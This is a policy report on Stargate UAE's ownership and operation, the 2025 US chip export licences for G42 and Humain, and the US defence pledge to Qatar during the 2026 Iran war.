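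### Who owns, equips and runs Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE mixes American and Emirati control more thoroughly. The planned 1-gigawatt cluster is the first part of the 5-gigawatt campus that the two countries' presidents unveiled in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), another Reuters story, puts the cluster's cost at $30 billion.

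The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, and Emirati law applies there regardless of who owns the land. G42 is paying for the buildings, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*, and Khazna is developing them. The American private equity firm Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX own minority stakes in Khazna, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Khazna breaks ground on two data centers in Abu Dhabi*.

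Nvidia supplies the chips, and G42 appears to be buying at least the first of them. In November 2025, G42 received permission to import up to 35,000 GB300s. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 megawatts online, according to TNW.

The first phase would need more than 35,000 GB300s. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers, estimates that the phase's 200 megawatts would provide computing power equal to 253,000 H100s. If a GB300 does roughly the work of two and a half H100s, that equals about 100,000 GB300s, so 35,000 would fill about a third of the phase. G42 may have bought more since July 2026, when it gained temporary access to chips without a licence, or an American partner may own the rest.

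OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster, and Cisco will provide network security and connections, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025) on the UAE president's official website, mohamedbinzayed.ae. Because Oracle rents out data centers, it would probably manage the machines while OpenAI runs its models on them.

The two governments agreed that only American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers would get the campus's computing power, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). They also promised to cooperate on customer checks. But cloud providers rent computing power to their own customers, so other organizations could still use the campus. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes potential customers up to 2,000 miles away. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the finished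 cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. The Emirati state could therefore become one of the main users of a cluster that only American or approved companies may rent directly.

Little or none of the planned gigawatt was running in late 2026. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala, had said the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of that year (The National, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025). By June the target was the end of the year (TradeArabia, *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi this year*, 2026). EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described the first phase as expected in 2026 on 26 October, and a mid-November press release, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026),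 said much the same.

Those dates fit Epoch AI's projection that the first two buildings would start operating in December 2026. Epoch AI had seen no clear sign of further buildings as of November 2025, and it projects the full gigawatt for around the start of 2028. The Straits Times reported that Emirati officials began to consider spreading the campus's later phases across the country after the Iranian attacks of 2026, though G42 says work is progressing as planned.

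### What the operator controls and what the host controls

Administrator accounts give an operator its most direct control. Whoever holds them can create and delete users, read the logs, move computing jobs between machines and shut customers out. A cloud company can usually do all of this from another country. Customer screening depends on the same access, because a check at sign-up won't reveal whether an approved customer later starts working for someone else. G42 has separately agreed to build a monitoring system that would let US officials see who is using the clusters it owns.

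Withholding software updates is a slower form of leverage. A data center needs regular fixes for security holes and faults, and American companies supply much of that software. If they stopped, the machines would keep running on the old versions but gradually become less secure and reliable.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them has the model, and no later decision in Washington can take it back. An operator can encrypt stored weights, but the chips have to read them to run the model. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that encrypting weights in use was not yet possible and that promising methods were at least a year away. Microsoft was instead considering a "vault within a vault", a separate area inside the data center with its own entry restrictions. At the time, no US regulation restricted the export of weights. The diffusion rule would have covered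 them, but after its withdrawal companies could largely decide for themselves which models to keep in Abu Dhabi.

The operator also decides who may enter the server halls, but this control depends on the host government, because Emirati police can enter the site even if they are not on the access list.

The UAE also controls the electricity. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). No operator could replace that supply with its own generators for long. American companies also need Emirati visas for their foreign staff. Microsoft has almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the country, from 40 nationalities, though fewer than 100 are engineers.

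The table shows what each side would keep if Washington ordered American companies to stop serving a site and Emirati authorities took it over.

| Form of control | Who has it in normal times | What happens after a break |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator accounts | Operator | Operator can lock them from abroad, but the host can try to wipe the machines and start again |
| Software updates | Operator and its suppliers | American suppliers can stop them, while installed versions keep running |
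| Customer screening | Operator | Ends when the operator leaves |
| Entry to the server halls | Operator, under Emirati law | Passes to the host |
| Model weights | Operator | Safe if the operator deletes them in time or never stored them there |
| Electricity, land and buildings | Host, including G42 | Stay with the host |
| Local law and staff visas | Host | Stay with the host |

The United States would keep the controls it can use from outside the UAE and could refuse to supply more chips. The UAE would still have everything inside its borders, including the chips already delivered. Its engineers could probably get many of them working again with freely available software and models, although repairs would be difficult and the hardware would soon be outdated. *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, a mid-2025 Just Security analysis, raises the possibility that a Gulf government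 would try to seize the chips if AI became important enough to it. Less drastically, the government could freeze payments or return to Chinese suppliers.

Who owns the chips would affect how drastically the UAE had to act to take control of them. Seizing Microsoft's chips would be expropriation and would frighten off other foreign investors. If G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE, it could remove the American operators by ending a contract. US law would still restrict where G42 could send the chips, but the conflict would look much more like an ordinary business dispute. Just Security raises a related concern that G42 might own the whole cluster while American companies only rent their share.

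Some commentators have proposed "data embassies", which would put the data in these centers under US jurisdiction. This would help an American company resist an Emirati court order for a customer's files. It would help much less if the UAE broke with the United States, because it depends on the Emirati government respecting the arrangement.

### American control or American lobbying?

Supporters of the arrangement argue that having American companies run the data centers keeps the technology under American control, and the Microsoft case gives them some good evidence. Microsoft's 2024 licence excluded Chinese users, and the company has strong legal and reputational reasons to comply. G42 gave up Huawei's equipment and moved to an American cloud provider, on which much of Abu Dhabi's public administration is also set to rely.

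Much of this evidence, however, is the companies' own account of what they promised. Microsoft hasn't published audit results that would show how well the checks work. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress in February 2026 that thorough due diligence had been done and that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its Chinese ties. This is stronger than a company's own assurance, but Helberg was also defending his administration's chip sales.

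Critics worry that a company with billions invested in a country will argue for that country's interests in Washington. Smith's public statements fit this worry. In September 2024, while Microsoft's shipments faced delays, he called for "clarity and consistency" in US export controls. In July 2025 he warned against new controls and suggested that the administration expand its UAE deal or repeat it elsewhere, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds on AI Chip Deal With UAE* (2025). That November he told Semafor, "The day should come when G42 gets its own license applications approved." He was both a director of G42 and the president of Microsoft, which needed licences itself.

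The Commerce Department approved chips for G42 nine days after Semafor published the interview. Smith's remarks probably had little effect on the decision, because the two governments had been discussing the exports since May and the Saudi crown prince was visiting Washington that week. Microsoft would oppose tight export rules even if it had no stake in G42, since it sells cloud services worldwide. Its UAE investment gives it another reason to oppose them and a reason to speak up for G42 in particular.

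American AI companies don't all lobby for the same policies. Anthropic supported the Biden administration's diffusion rule and called for keeping chips in democratic countries, according to Just Security. Elon Musk reportedly opposed the UAE deal because he thought it favoured OpenAI over other companies, including his own xAI. Both objections came from companies outside the deal, though xAI soon became a likely candidate for some of the campus's capacity. A company that gets a place there has much less reason to object. By October 2025, G42 was also in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and AMD, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025), so the number of American companies with a stake in the deal may well grow.

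Both views can be right, because they concern different decisions. An American operator loses little by turning away a Chinese customer and risks its licence if it doesn't. Shutting the site over a dispute between Washington and Abu Dhabi would cost it billions. American operation therefore makes the everyday rules easier to enforce, but it also makes it harder for Washington to threaten a complete cutoff. Even delaying the next chip shipment can hurt American companies, as Microsoft's near-shortage in 2025 showed.

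OpenAI may face a greater conflict of interest than Microsoft, which stresses that it is spending its own money in the UAE rather than raising money there. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services. Funds from the region were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). If those talks succeed, OpenAI will depend on investors from the region for some of its capital while it is supposed to screen users at Stargate UAE.

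## The 2025 chip licences for G42 and Humain

While American companies were building up their Gulf data centers, G42 and Humain wanted to buy advanced chips in their own names, which required licences. In 2025 the Trump administration kept both companies waiting while it asked for concessions in return. This is the closest case to a direct trade of chips for concessions, but it is hard to judge because the governments published few of the terms and most of the numbers come from anonymous sources quoted in the press.

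### What Washington promised in May 2025

The licence requirement predated the deal. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the rules to the UAE and other countries because officials feared that Chinese companies would get the chips through intermediaries, according to a Bloomberg story in Fortune (2025).

The AI diffusion rule would have added a cap on chip exports to the existing licence requirement. The administration dropped the rule in May 2025 but kept the requirement, so G42 and Humain still needed BIS's approval to get chips. This may have suited Washington, because buyers know roughly how many chips to expect under a published cap, while the number is open to bargaining without one.

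On 15 May, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership framework, with the 5-gigawatt campus as its first project. They didn't say how many chips the UAE would get. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that a draft agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, at least through 2027 and perhaps until 2030 (Malay Mail, 2025). G42 would get 100,000 of them a year, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would get the rest. The sources warned that the terms could still change.

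| Subject | What officials stated | What unnamed sources told reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | No figure | 500,000 a year, including 100,000 for G42 |
| Matching investment | The UAE will invest in, build or finance US data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE | In May: a similar US facility for each one G42 builds. In October: a dollar of investment for each dollar of chips |
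| Security | Strong protections against diversion, regular audits, and Emirati security rules closer to American ones | A working group would settle the requirements later |
| China | No mention by name | Some US officials wanted to keep chips from G42 because of its Chinese ties |

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) gives the official version of the matching promise. Taken literally, the promise is a large commitment, since a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would oblige the UAE to support 5 gigawatts in the United States. But it sets no minimum share of the funding, so the UAE might be able to count an American data center's full capacity after paying for only part of it.

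Matching the chips dollar for dollar would cost the UAE much less than the roughly $1.4 trillion over ten years reported in Middle East Eye's *US approves AI chip exports to UAE*. That figure is the size of a general investment pledge that the UAE had already made in March. If a chip and its share of the server cost $50,000, which is only an assumption, 500,000 chips a year for ten years would cost $250 billion.

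The Emirati ambassador gave more detail on security than the American announcements did. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) describes a "Regulated Technology Environment" for approved Emirati organisations, with regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments.

### Six months of waiting

The deal met resistance almost immediately. One of Reuters' sources said opposition inside the US government had grown over the previous day. Some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would fully separate from China, whatever it promised. In a letter to the secretaries of state and commerce, Senate Democrats (2025) warned that China's military could use Gulf data centers to train its models. They also objected that the sales would take scarce chips from American start-ups.

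The administration paused the sale that summer because some officials feared the technology would reach China, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Mezha's *US suspends UAE deal to purchase NVIDIA chips*. The Commerce Department had no plans at that point to let G42 have its one-fifth share of the chips.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, thought the fear of smuggling was overblown. He argued in July that the newest server racks are about 2.4 metres tall and extremely heavy, so an inspector could visit a data center and count them (The National, 2025). Counting racks would expose theft but not remote use, which is how the Chinese military would most likely get access to the chips.

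By October, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the UAE to finalise its American investments before he authorised the chips, according to another Wall Street Journal report, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report*. The delay annoyed several administration officials as well as Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang.

A few days later the first licences under the May agreement became public. They covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American customers in the UAE such as Oracle, but none for G42, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). Arabian Business relayed that Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the approval came after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in the United States, but wouldn't put a figure on the chips or the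 investment.

Holding the chips back probably cost Nvidia little. The senators' letter cited Nvidia's warning that its latest processors were backlogged until the end of 2025, so it could sell the chips to other customers instead of the UAE. The delay was harder on American companies that were short of computing capacity in the UAE, such as Microsoft. Washington could ease that shortage by licensing them first, and still make G42 wait.

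Saudi Arabia's talks moved more slowly. In late October Tareq Amin, Humain's chief executive, said the company had given US officials detailed guarantees, including one that it would not buy equipment from Huawei. "In our case, I will never do that," he told Bloomberg (*Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech*, 2025).

Trump made the outcome hard to predict. Asked about China in a television interview published at the start of November, he said of Nvidia's most advanced chips that "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States" (Fortune, 2025). He made no exception for the Gulf.

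Less than three weeks later, on 19 November, his administration authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GB300 chips. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Commerce Department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said that BIS would monitor compliance. The department did not publish the requirements. The Middle East Institute urged it to do so and to set a delivery timetable, because AI chips lose much of their value once a newer generation comes out. A delay can therefore hurt a buyer even if the licence eventually arrives.

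### How far 35,000 chips go

Estimates of how much power these chips need vary. The Middle East Institute assumes about 500,000 chips per gigawatt, or 2 kilowatts each. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, used the same ratio to estimate that the 5-gigawatt campus could support 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, as The National (2025) reported. But Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) equates 35,000 chips with 100 megawatts, or nearly 2.9 kilowatts each. The main figures here assume 2 kilowatts per chip, and the table gives both.

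| Quantity | Chips | Megawatts at 2 kW per chip | Megawatts at 2.9 kW per chip | 35,000 chips as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 authorization, per company | 35,000 | 70 | 100 | 100% |
| G42's reported share for one year | 100,000 | 200 | 290 | 35% |
| The UAE's reported total for one year | 500,000 | 1,000 | 1,430 | 7% |
| Humain's plan for three years | 600,000 | 1,200 | 1,710 | 6% |

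G42 received permission for about a third of the chips the draft would have given it in 2025 alone, and about an eighth of the 300,000 it would reportedly have received from 2025 to 2027. The authorized chips would fill 1.4 percent of the full campus.

G42's first authorization, though it came from a friendlier administration, was apparently only slightly larger than the Biden administration's abandoned cap for the UAE. Reuters' sources estimated that 100,000 chips for G42 would be three or four times the computing power available to the UAE under the Biden rules, which implies an old limit of roughly 25,000 to 33,000 of the same chips. The comparison is rough because the sources didn't specify the period the old limit covered.

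Humain's figure of 600,000 chips is a goal, not an order. In May 2025 Nvidia described a Saudi plan for up to 500 megawatts and several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000. On the day of the November authorization, Nvidia and Humain raised the figure to as many as 600,000 over three years but added sites in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. Chips installed in America need no export licence. If Humain meant to put half of the 600,000 in Saudi Arabia, which it hasn't said, the authorization covered 12 percent of its needs there.

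Washington licensed the same number of chips for both companies, although G42 had spent years reducing its Chinese ties and had a reported claim to 100,000 chips a year, while Humain was six months old. The quantities would probably have differed if Washington had set them by investment or security record. It seems more likely that Washington wanted to treat two rival neighbours equally in the week of the Saudi crown prince's visit.

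### Deliveries, and Humain in late 2026

Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, and some Saudi government services reportedly use them. According to Just Security, G42 had received only a "first batch" of unstated size before the UAE rule changed the company's position in July 2026. Nobody has published a running total of the chips either company has received.

Official Emirati targets would require far more chips than G42's licence allowed. In June 2026 the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026) gave a target of 500 megawatts at the Abu Dhabi campus by the end of the year, compared with 200 megawatts in most other reports. That would take about 250,000 chips, seven times G42's authorization, so most would have to come from American companies or through later approvals.

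Humain hasn't relied on Nvidia alone. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that systems with AMD's MI355X chips were serving Humain's customers by August 2026. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* reports that Humain has also installed Qualcomm hardware.

In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a plan for about 27,000 more chips and up to 84 megawatts. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) relays the details:

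- About 6,000 B300s, a Blackwell chip, would use 14 megawatts. Humain plans to start installing them before the end of 2026.
- About 21,000 chips from Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin generation would use 70 megawatts and start work in mid-2027. An unnamed US customer would get 50 of those megawatts and Humain's own cloud the other 20. These projects still depend on final agreements.

The plan averages 3.1 kilowatts per chip, more than either ratio in the table, mainly because of the Vera Rubin systems. It also leaves Humain with fewer chips than the headline number. If the US customer's share of the Vera Rubins matches its share of the power, it gets about 15,000 chips, leaving roughly 12,000 for Humain and its other customers.

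Humain hasn't said whether the 27,000 chips count towards the 600,000 in the three-year plan. Even if they come on top of the 35,000 authorised in 2025, the total is 62,000, about a tenth of the plan, and one of the three years has passed. Elon Musk's company xAI has separately announced a 500-megawatt data center with Humain, which would need about 250,000 chips.

The B300s may fit within the existing authorization. The Vera Rubins probably need new approval, or would at least use up the remaining allowance quickly, because the Commerce Department set the limit in GB300 equivalents and a more powerful chip counts as more than one. The July 2026 rule did not cover Saudi Arabia, so BIS still decides whether to approve exports there.

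*Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) explains why those decisions should worry Gulf governments. Huang resigned that November in a scandal involving China, which gave members of Congress new arguments for tighter chip controls. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but pay more attention to compliance.

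However, money and demand may constrain Humain more than licences do. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, paid $2.6 billion for 49 percent of Humain, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). That price values Humain at about $5.3 billion, while 600,000 chips would cost $30 billion at the same assumed $50,000 each. Humain could borrow or have its customers pay, but Just Security also reports signs of weakening Gulf demand for the best chips. It notes that Saudi officials had started to emphasise using AI over training new models even before the Iran war. A threat to withhold chips is weaker if the buyer isn't ready to install them.

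### Could the Gulf have bought elsewhere?

Huawei was the only serious alternative to American chips, and it had few to spare. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to companies in China. Kessler had an interest in showing that export controls worked, but analysts also thought that Huawei's output was well below Chinese demand.

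The difference in performance makes the shortage worse. If Huawei's Ascend 910C does 60 percent as much work as an H100, and a GB300 does 2.5 times as much as an H100, one GB300 does the work of about four Ascends. Replacing one company's 35,000 GB300s would take about 146,000 Ascends, nearly three quarters of Huawei's maximum output for 2025. Replacing G42's reported 100,000 a year would take twice Huawei's maximum. The Ascends would also need more electricity for the same work, though that matters less in the Gulf than in most places.

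Huawei may have made considerably more chips in 2026, but Chinese companies were still buying American ones in bulk. The US government approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). If Huawei could not meet demand at home, it was unlikely to have hundreds of thousands of chips for Abu Dhabi or Riyadh.

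Buying from Huawei also carried a legal risk. In May 2025 the Commerce Department declared that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world violates U.S. export controls" (Fortune, 2025). The department soon softened the wording to a warning about the risks, but a Gulf company that installed Ascends could still expect trouble with its next American licence. It couldn't easily add Chinese chips to an American supply, so choosing them would have meant giving up much better chips.

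Gulf companies can't avoid US export controls by buying from Nvidia's American rivals, such as AMD, Cerebras and Groq. The rules set limits by what a chip can do, whoever designed it, so an AMD processor as powerful as Nvidia's needs the same licence. Cerebras builds unusually large AI chips, and Groq designs chips for running finished models quickly, so both can replace Nvidia for some work. Buying from these rivals strengthens a Gulf company's position when it negotiates with Nvidia over price or delivery, but not in a dispute with BIS, which can also tighten the limits if a weaker chip becomes a popular substitute.

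China has much more to offer in software and networks. Its cloud and telecoms companies are already established in the region. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) describes cheap Chinese open-weight models as a challenge that chip controls may not meet. Anyone can download these models and run them on American chips. In September 2026 Saudi Arabia chose the Chinese company MiniMax for an Arabic model, according to a headline published with Al-Monitor's *China holds its ground in Middle East AI race* (2026). Washington can therefore make it very hard for Gulf companies to build a large AI data center without its consent, but has much less say over whose models they use.

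### Did the delay win concessions?

Investment is the best candidate for something the US gained by delaying the licences. Lutnick reportedly demanded finalised investments, the UAE then produced concrete plans, and the licences followed. In June 2026 the Emirati embassy described a progress report that put the country "significantly ahead" of its first-year investment targets. But the UAE had promised the money two months before the May framework, and its funds were already buying into American AI companies because they expected to profit. The delay probably got Abu Dhabi to settle on projects sooner, but there is little evidence that it brought in much money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

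Washington also required both companies to meet security and reporting conditions. Nobody outside the governments and the companies can say how demanding these are. Humain's conditions still apply, but G42's covered new shipments for less than eight months, until BIS loosened its rules for the UAE in July 2026.

The delay won few concessions on China from G42 beyond those it had made before Microsoft's investment. Humain's promise was new but demanded little, because such a young company had no large Huawei network to replace. It also does not bind the Saudi government, which still works with Chinese companies. The Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* (2026) argues that diplomatic assurances from G42 are not enough either, and that Washington needs independent checks of the company's operations, ownership and partnerships. American officials were also asking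 Gulf companies to limit their ties to China shortly before approving far larger chip sales to China itself.

The pressure might have worked better if US officials had agreed on what they wanted. The UAE could meet Lutnick's reported demand by announcing projects. Officials who distrusted G42 wanted to deny it chips altogether, so no investment would have satisfied them, while Sacks wanted the sale to go ahead. Abu Dhabi couldn't tell which of them it had to convince. Sheikh Tahnoon also bought a stake in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company before the approvals, which makes it even harder to say why Washington finally approved the chips.

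The UAE took the delay calmly in public. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, called the November decision a milestone in a "trusted and enduring partnership" and listed Emirati investments in the United States. Just Security reports, however, that Emirati leaders were increasingly frustrated with Washington by the start of the following summer, and blames both stalled chip exports and the war. They didn't turn to Huawei for chips, and could hardly have done so given its output. But they could press Washington to stop requiring licences, and they had good reason to after waiting six months for a third of the chips they had expected in the first year.

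## The US pledge to defend Qatar and the 2026 Iran war

On 29 September 2025, while G42 and Humain were still waiting for chips, President Trump signed Executive Order 14353, a written American promise to defend Qatar. No other Arab country had such a promise. Five months later the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran fired hundreds of missiles and drones at Qatar.

A government that relies on Washington for its defence might also follow American wishes on smaller matters, such as whose chips and cloud services it uses. That depends on how much the promise of defence is worth and whether Washington could credibly threaten to withdraw it.

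### What the order promises

*Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar* (2025), published in the Federal Register, makes it US policy "to guarantee the security and territorial integrity" of Qatar against external attack. Its stated reasons include that Qatar hosts American forces and works as a mediator.

Under the order, the United States must regard any armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to US peace and security. It must take "all lawful and appropriate measures" in response, which may be diplomatic, economic or, if necessary, military. The Secretary of War, as the administration calls the defense secretary, must maintain joint plans with Qatar for a rapid response. The Secretary of State must reaffirm the assurance, coordinate support from allies and keep working with Qatar on mediation.

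The order doesn't define an armed attack or critical infrastructure, so it is unclear whether it covers a cyberattack or a strike on a privately owned data center. It also doesn't specify who decides that an attack has happened or how soon the United States must respond. A president could answer a missile strike with sanctions and still claim to have taken "appropriate" measures. Any action depends on existing law and on money from Congress, and nobody can enforce the promise in an American court.

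Qatar doesn't have to do anything in return. The order sets no conditions about China and doesn't mention AI, chips or any other technology.

### How Qatar obtained it

Two attacks on Qatar led to the order. In June 2025 Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid Air Base, the largest American base in the region, because the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The Algemeiner's *Trump Order Pledges US Will Defend Qatar in Event of Attack* notes that the United States did not respond militarily. On 9 September Israel, a US ally, bombed Hamas officials in Doha, where they were discussing a Gaza ceasefire proposal that Trump had endorsed. The strike killed six people but missed its main targets.

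Qatar then suspended its mediation between Israel and Hamas and demanded an apology and assurances. It got both on 29 September, when Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, apologised by telephone from the Oval Office and Trump signed the order. The same day, the White House published a 20-point plan for Gaza, which it wanted Qatar to take to Hamas. Axios' *Trump gives Qatar unprecedented security guarantee after Israeli attack* (2025) describes the guarantee as part of Qatar's "compensation" for the Israeli strike.

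Qatar held most of the leverage in this episode. It withheld a service that Trump badly wanted that month and could resume it without giving up much. Trump had other reasons to please Qatar, which had promised more than $243 billion in contracts and investments and had given his administration a Boeing 747. He may also have wanted to reassure other Gulf governments. Saudi Arabia had signed a mutual defence pact with Pakistan about a week after the Israeli strike, although *Why Trump's Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the pact had been planned for months or even years.

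### How binding the promise is

Just Security's *Some Questions About Trump's Order Pledging to Defend Qatar's Security* finds the order's commitments as far-reaching as those the United States has made to its closest treaty allies. Their wording goes slightly further. The NATO treaty lets each member take such action "as it deems necessary", and the treaties with Japan, South Korea and the Philippines refer to each country's constitutional processes, which protects the role of Congress. The order has neither qualification, though the word "appropriate" gives a president similar discretion.

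The 2023 agreement with Bahrain promises much less. If someone attacks or threatens Bahrain, the United States must consult it at a senior level but has no duty to help defend it.

| | Executive Order 14353 | 2023 agreement with Bahrain | Treaties with Japan, South Korea and the Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| US promise after an attack | Take "all lawful and appropriate measures" | Consult at senior level | Act to meet the danger |
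| Partner's duty to help defend the US | None | None | Some, under mutual defence terms |
| Senate consent | No | No | Yes |
| How the US can end it | Any president can revoke it at once | A president can withdraw without the Senate | After a year's notice, in practice by the president alone |

The order is therefore broad but easy to cancel. It is a president's instruction to his own officials, whereas the Bahrain agreement, though narrower, is between two governments.

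The order might still bind the United States internationally. Just Security cites a 1974 ruling in which the International Court of Justice held France to a public declaration that it would stop nuclear tests in the Pacific. A unilateral statement can create a legal duty if the state intends it to, and the order's repeated use of "shall" suggests that the United States did. But the promise isn't part of a treaty, and the administration has never explained what legal status it meant the order to have.

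Congress had no formal role in the pledge. In 1969 the Senate resolved that a promise to help a foreign country with armed force should be made only by the president and Congress together. A treaty with Qatar would have needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate, which was unlikely given Qatar's relations with Hamas and Iran. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that bypassing the Senate made the guarantee more vulnerable in the long term.

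The order may last longer than its legal form suggests, because any president who wants to keep Al Udeid has a good reason not to revoke it. But the base would then account for much of the US commitment, since the United States would have a strong interest in defending Qatar even without the order, at least while thousands of its troops are there.

### The war from February to December 2026

Iran's retaliation fell on all six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC): Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. It also effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Gulf, which carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil before the war. The main events were:

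- 28 February: The United States and Israel attacked Iran. Within 24 hours Iran had targeted every GCC state, which no single attacker had done before, as a researcher at Qatar University told Breaking Defense (2026).
- 18 March: Iran hit Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas export complex. Qatar ordered Iran's military and security attachés to leave.
- 8 April: The United States and Iran began a ceasefire, but Iranian attacks on Gulf states continued.
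- June: Qatar and Pakistan brokered an interim deal. Trump signed it at Versailles while suggesting that the war might not be over, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs MOU at Versailles*.
- 8 July: Trump threatened another night of strikes, hours after he had declared the ceasefire over. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump Warns Iran That US Is Preparing for More Strikes* (2026) reports that attacks on commercial ships had led to an exchange of fire the day before. Qatar, Bahrain and Kuwait reported new Iranian attacks that month, according to The Daily Star's *Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar report Iranian attacks* (2026).
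- 25 October: Qatari mediators gave Iran a new draft agreement, according to the Oman Observer's *Qatar presents Iran with new deal to end the war* (2026).
- 9 November: Trump met Qatar's prime minister and called renewed military action against Iran "quite unlikely", as reported by Abdalla (2026), in *Trump meets Qatari PM*.
- Early December: Trump said the United States was no longer seeking an agreement with Iran, according to Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues (2026), in *Middle East conflict*.

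On 5 December the war had no foreseeable end. The US and Iran were still exchanging strikes, though less often, according to ABC News' *Iran says war with US remains volatile* (2026), an Associated Press story. Qatar's prime minister said mediation sometimes reached a stalemate.

### Attacks on each Gulf state

The table lists counts of Iranian attacks on each country alongside the approximate number of American troops there before the war. The late March counts come from Arab News' *GCC received 83% of Iran’s missiles and drones*, and the early June counts come from Kurdistan24's *Iran Launches Over 7,000 Attacks on Gulf States Since February, Report Says*.

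| Country | US troops before the war | Missiles and drones to late March | Missiles and drones to early June |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 3,500 | 2,156 | 2,846 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2,500 | 723 | 1,234 |
| Kuwait | 13,500 | 791 | 1,194 |
| Qatar | 10,000 | 270 | 737 |
| Bahrain | 9,000 | 429 | 700 |
| Oman | Few | 22 | 26 |
| Sum | | 4,391 | 6,737 |

The June report gives a total of 7,028, which is 291 more than the sum of its country figures. Qatar's count nearly tripled between the two dates, faster than any other country's, though the two counts may not use the same method. About three quarters of the weapons were drones.

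There is no comparable breakdown for the rest of the year. On 13 November the GCC's secretary-general told the United Nations that Iran had fired more than 7,000 missiles and drones at the Gulf states (Kossaify 2026, *Iran fired over 7,000 missiles and drones at Gulf nations*). The total had already passed 7,000 by early June, so most of the attacks probably came in the first months.

The death toll was low for so many attacks, but the economic damage was heavy. The Congressional Research Service's *The Arab Gulf States, the Iran Conflict, and U.S. Relations* (2026) reports about 28 deaths across the six Arab Gulf states by 20 May, not counting Americans. Energy analysts estimated that by early April Iran had destroyed more than $25 billion of oil and gas infrastructure in the Gulf. The strike on Ras Laffan alone cut Qatar's capacity to export liquefied natural gas by about 17 percent for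 up to five years.

### What the United States did for Qatar

The United States helped defend Qatar mainly with weapons and a shared air-defence network. American commanders credit better links between US and Gulf defences with stopping most of the incoming fire. On 1 May the State Department used emergency powers to bypass the usual review by Congress and approve new Patriot interceptors for Qatar, along with guided rockets that can shoot down drones. Qatar also defended itself, partly with American equipment. On 2 March its F-15s shot down two Iranian bombers approaching the country.

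American forces bombed Iran throughout the early weeks of the war, but they began before Iran fired at Qatar, so it is hard to count the bombing as help the order required.

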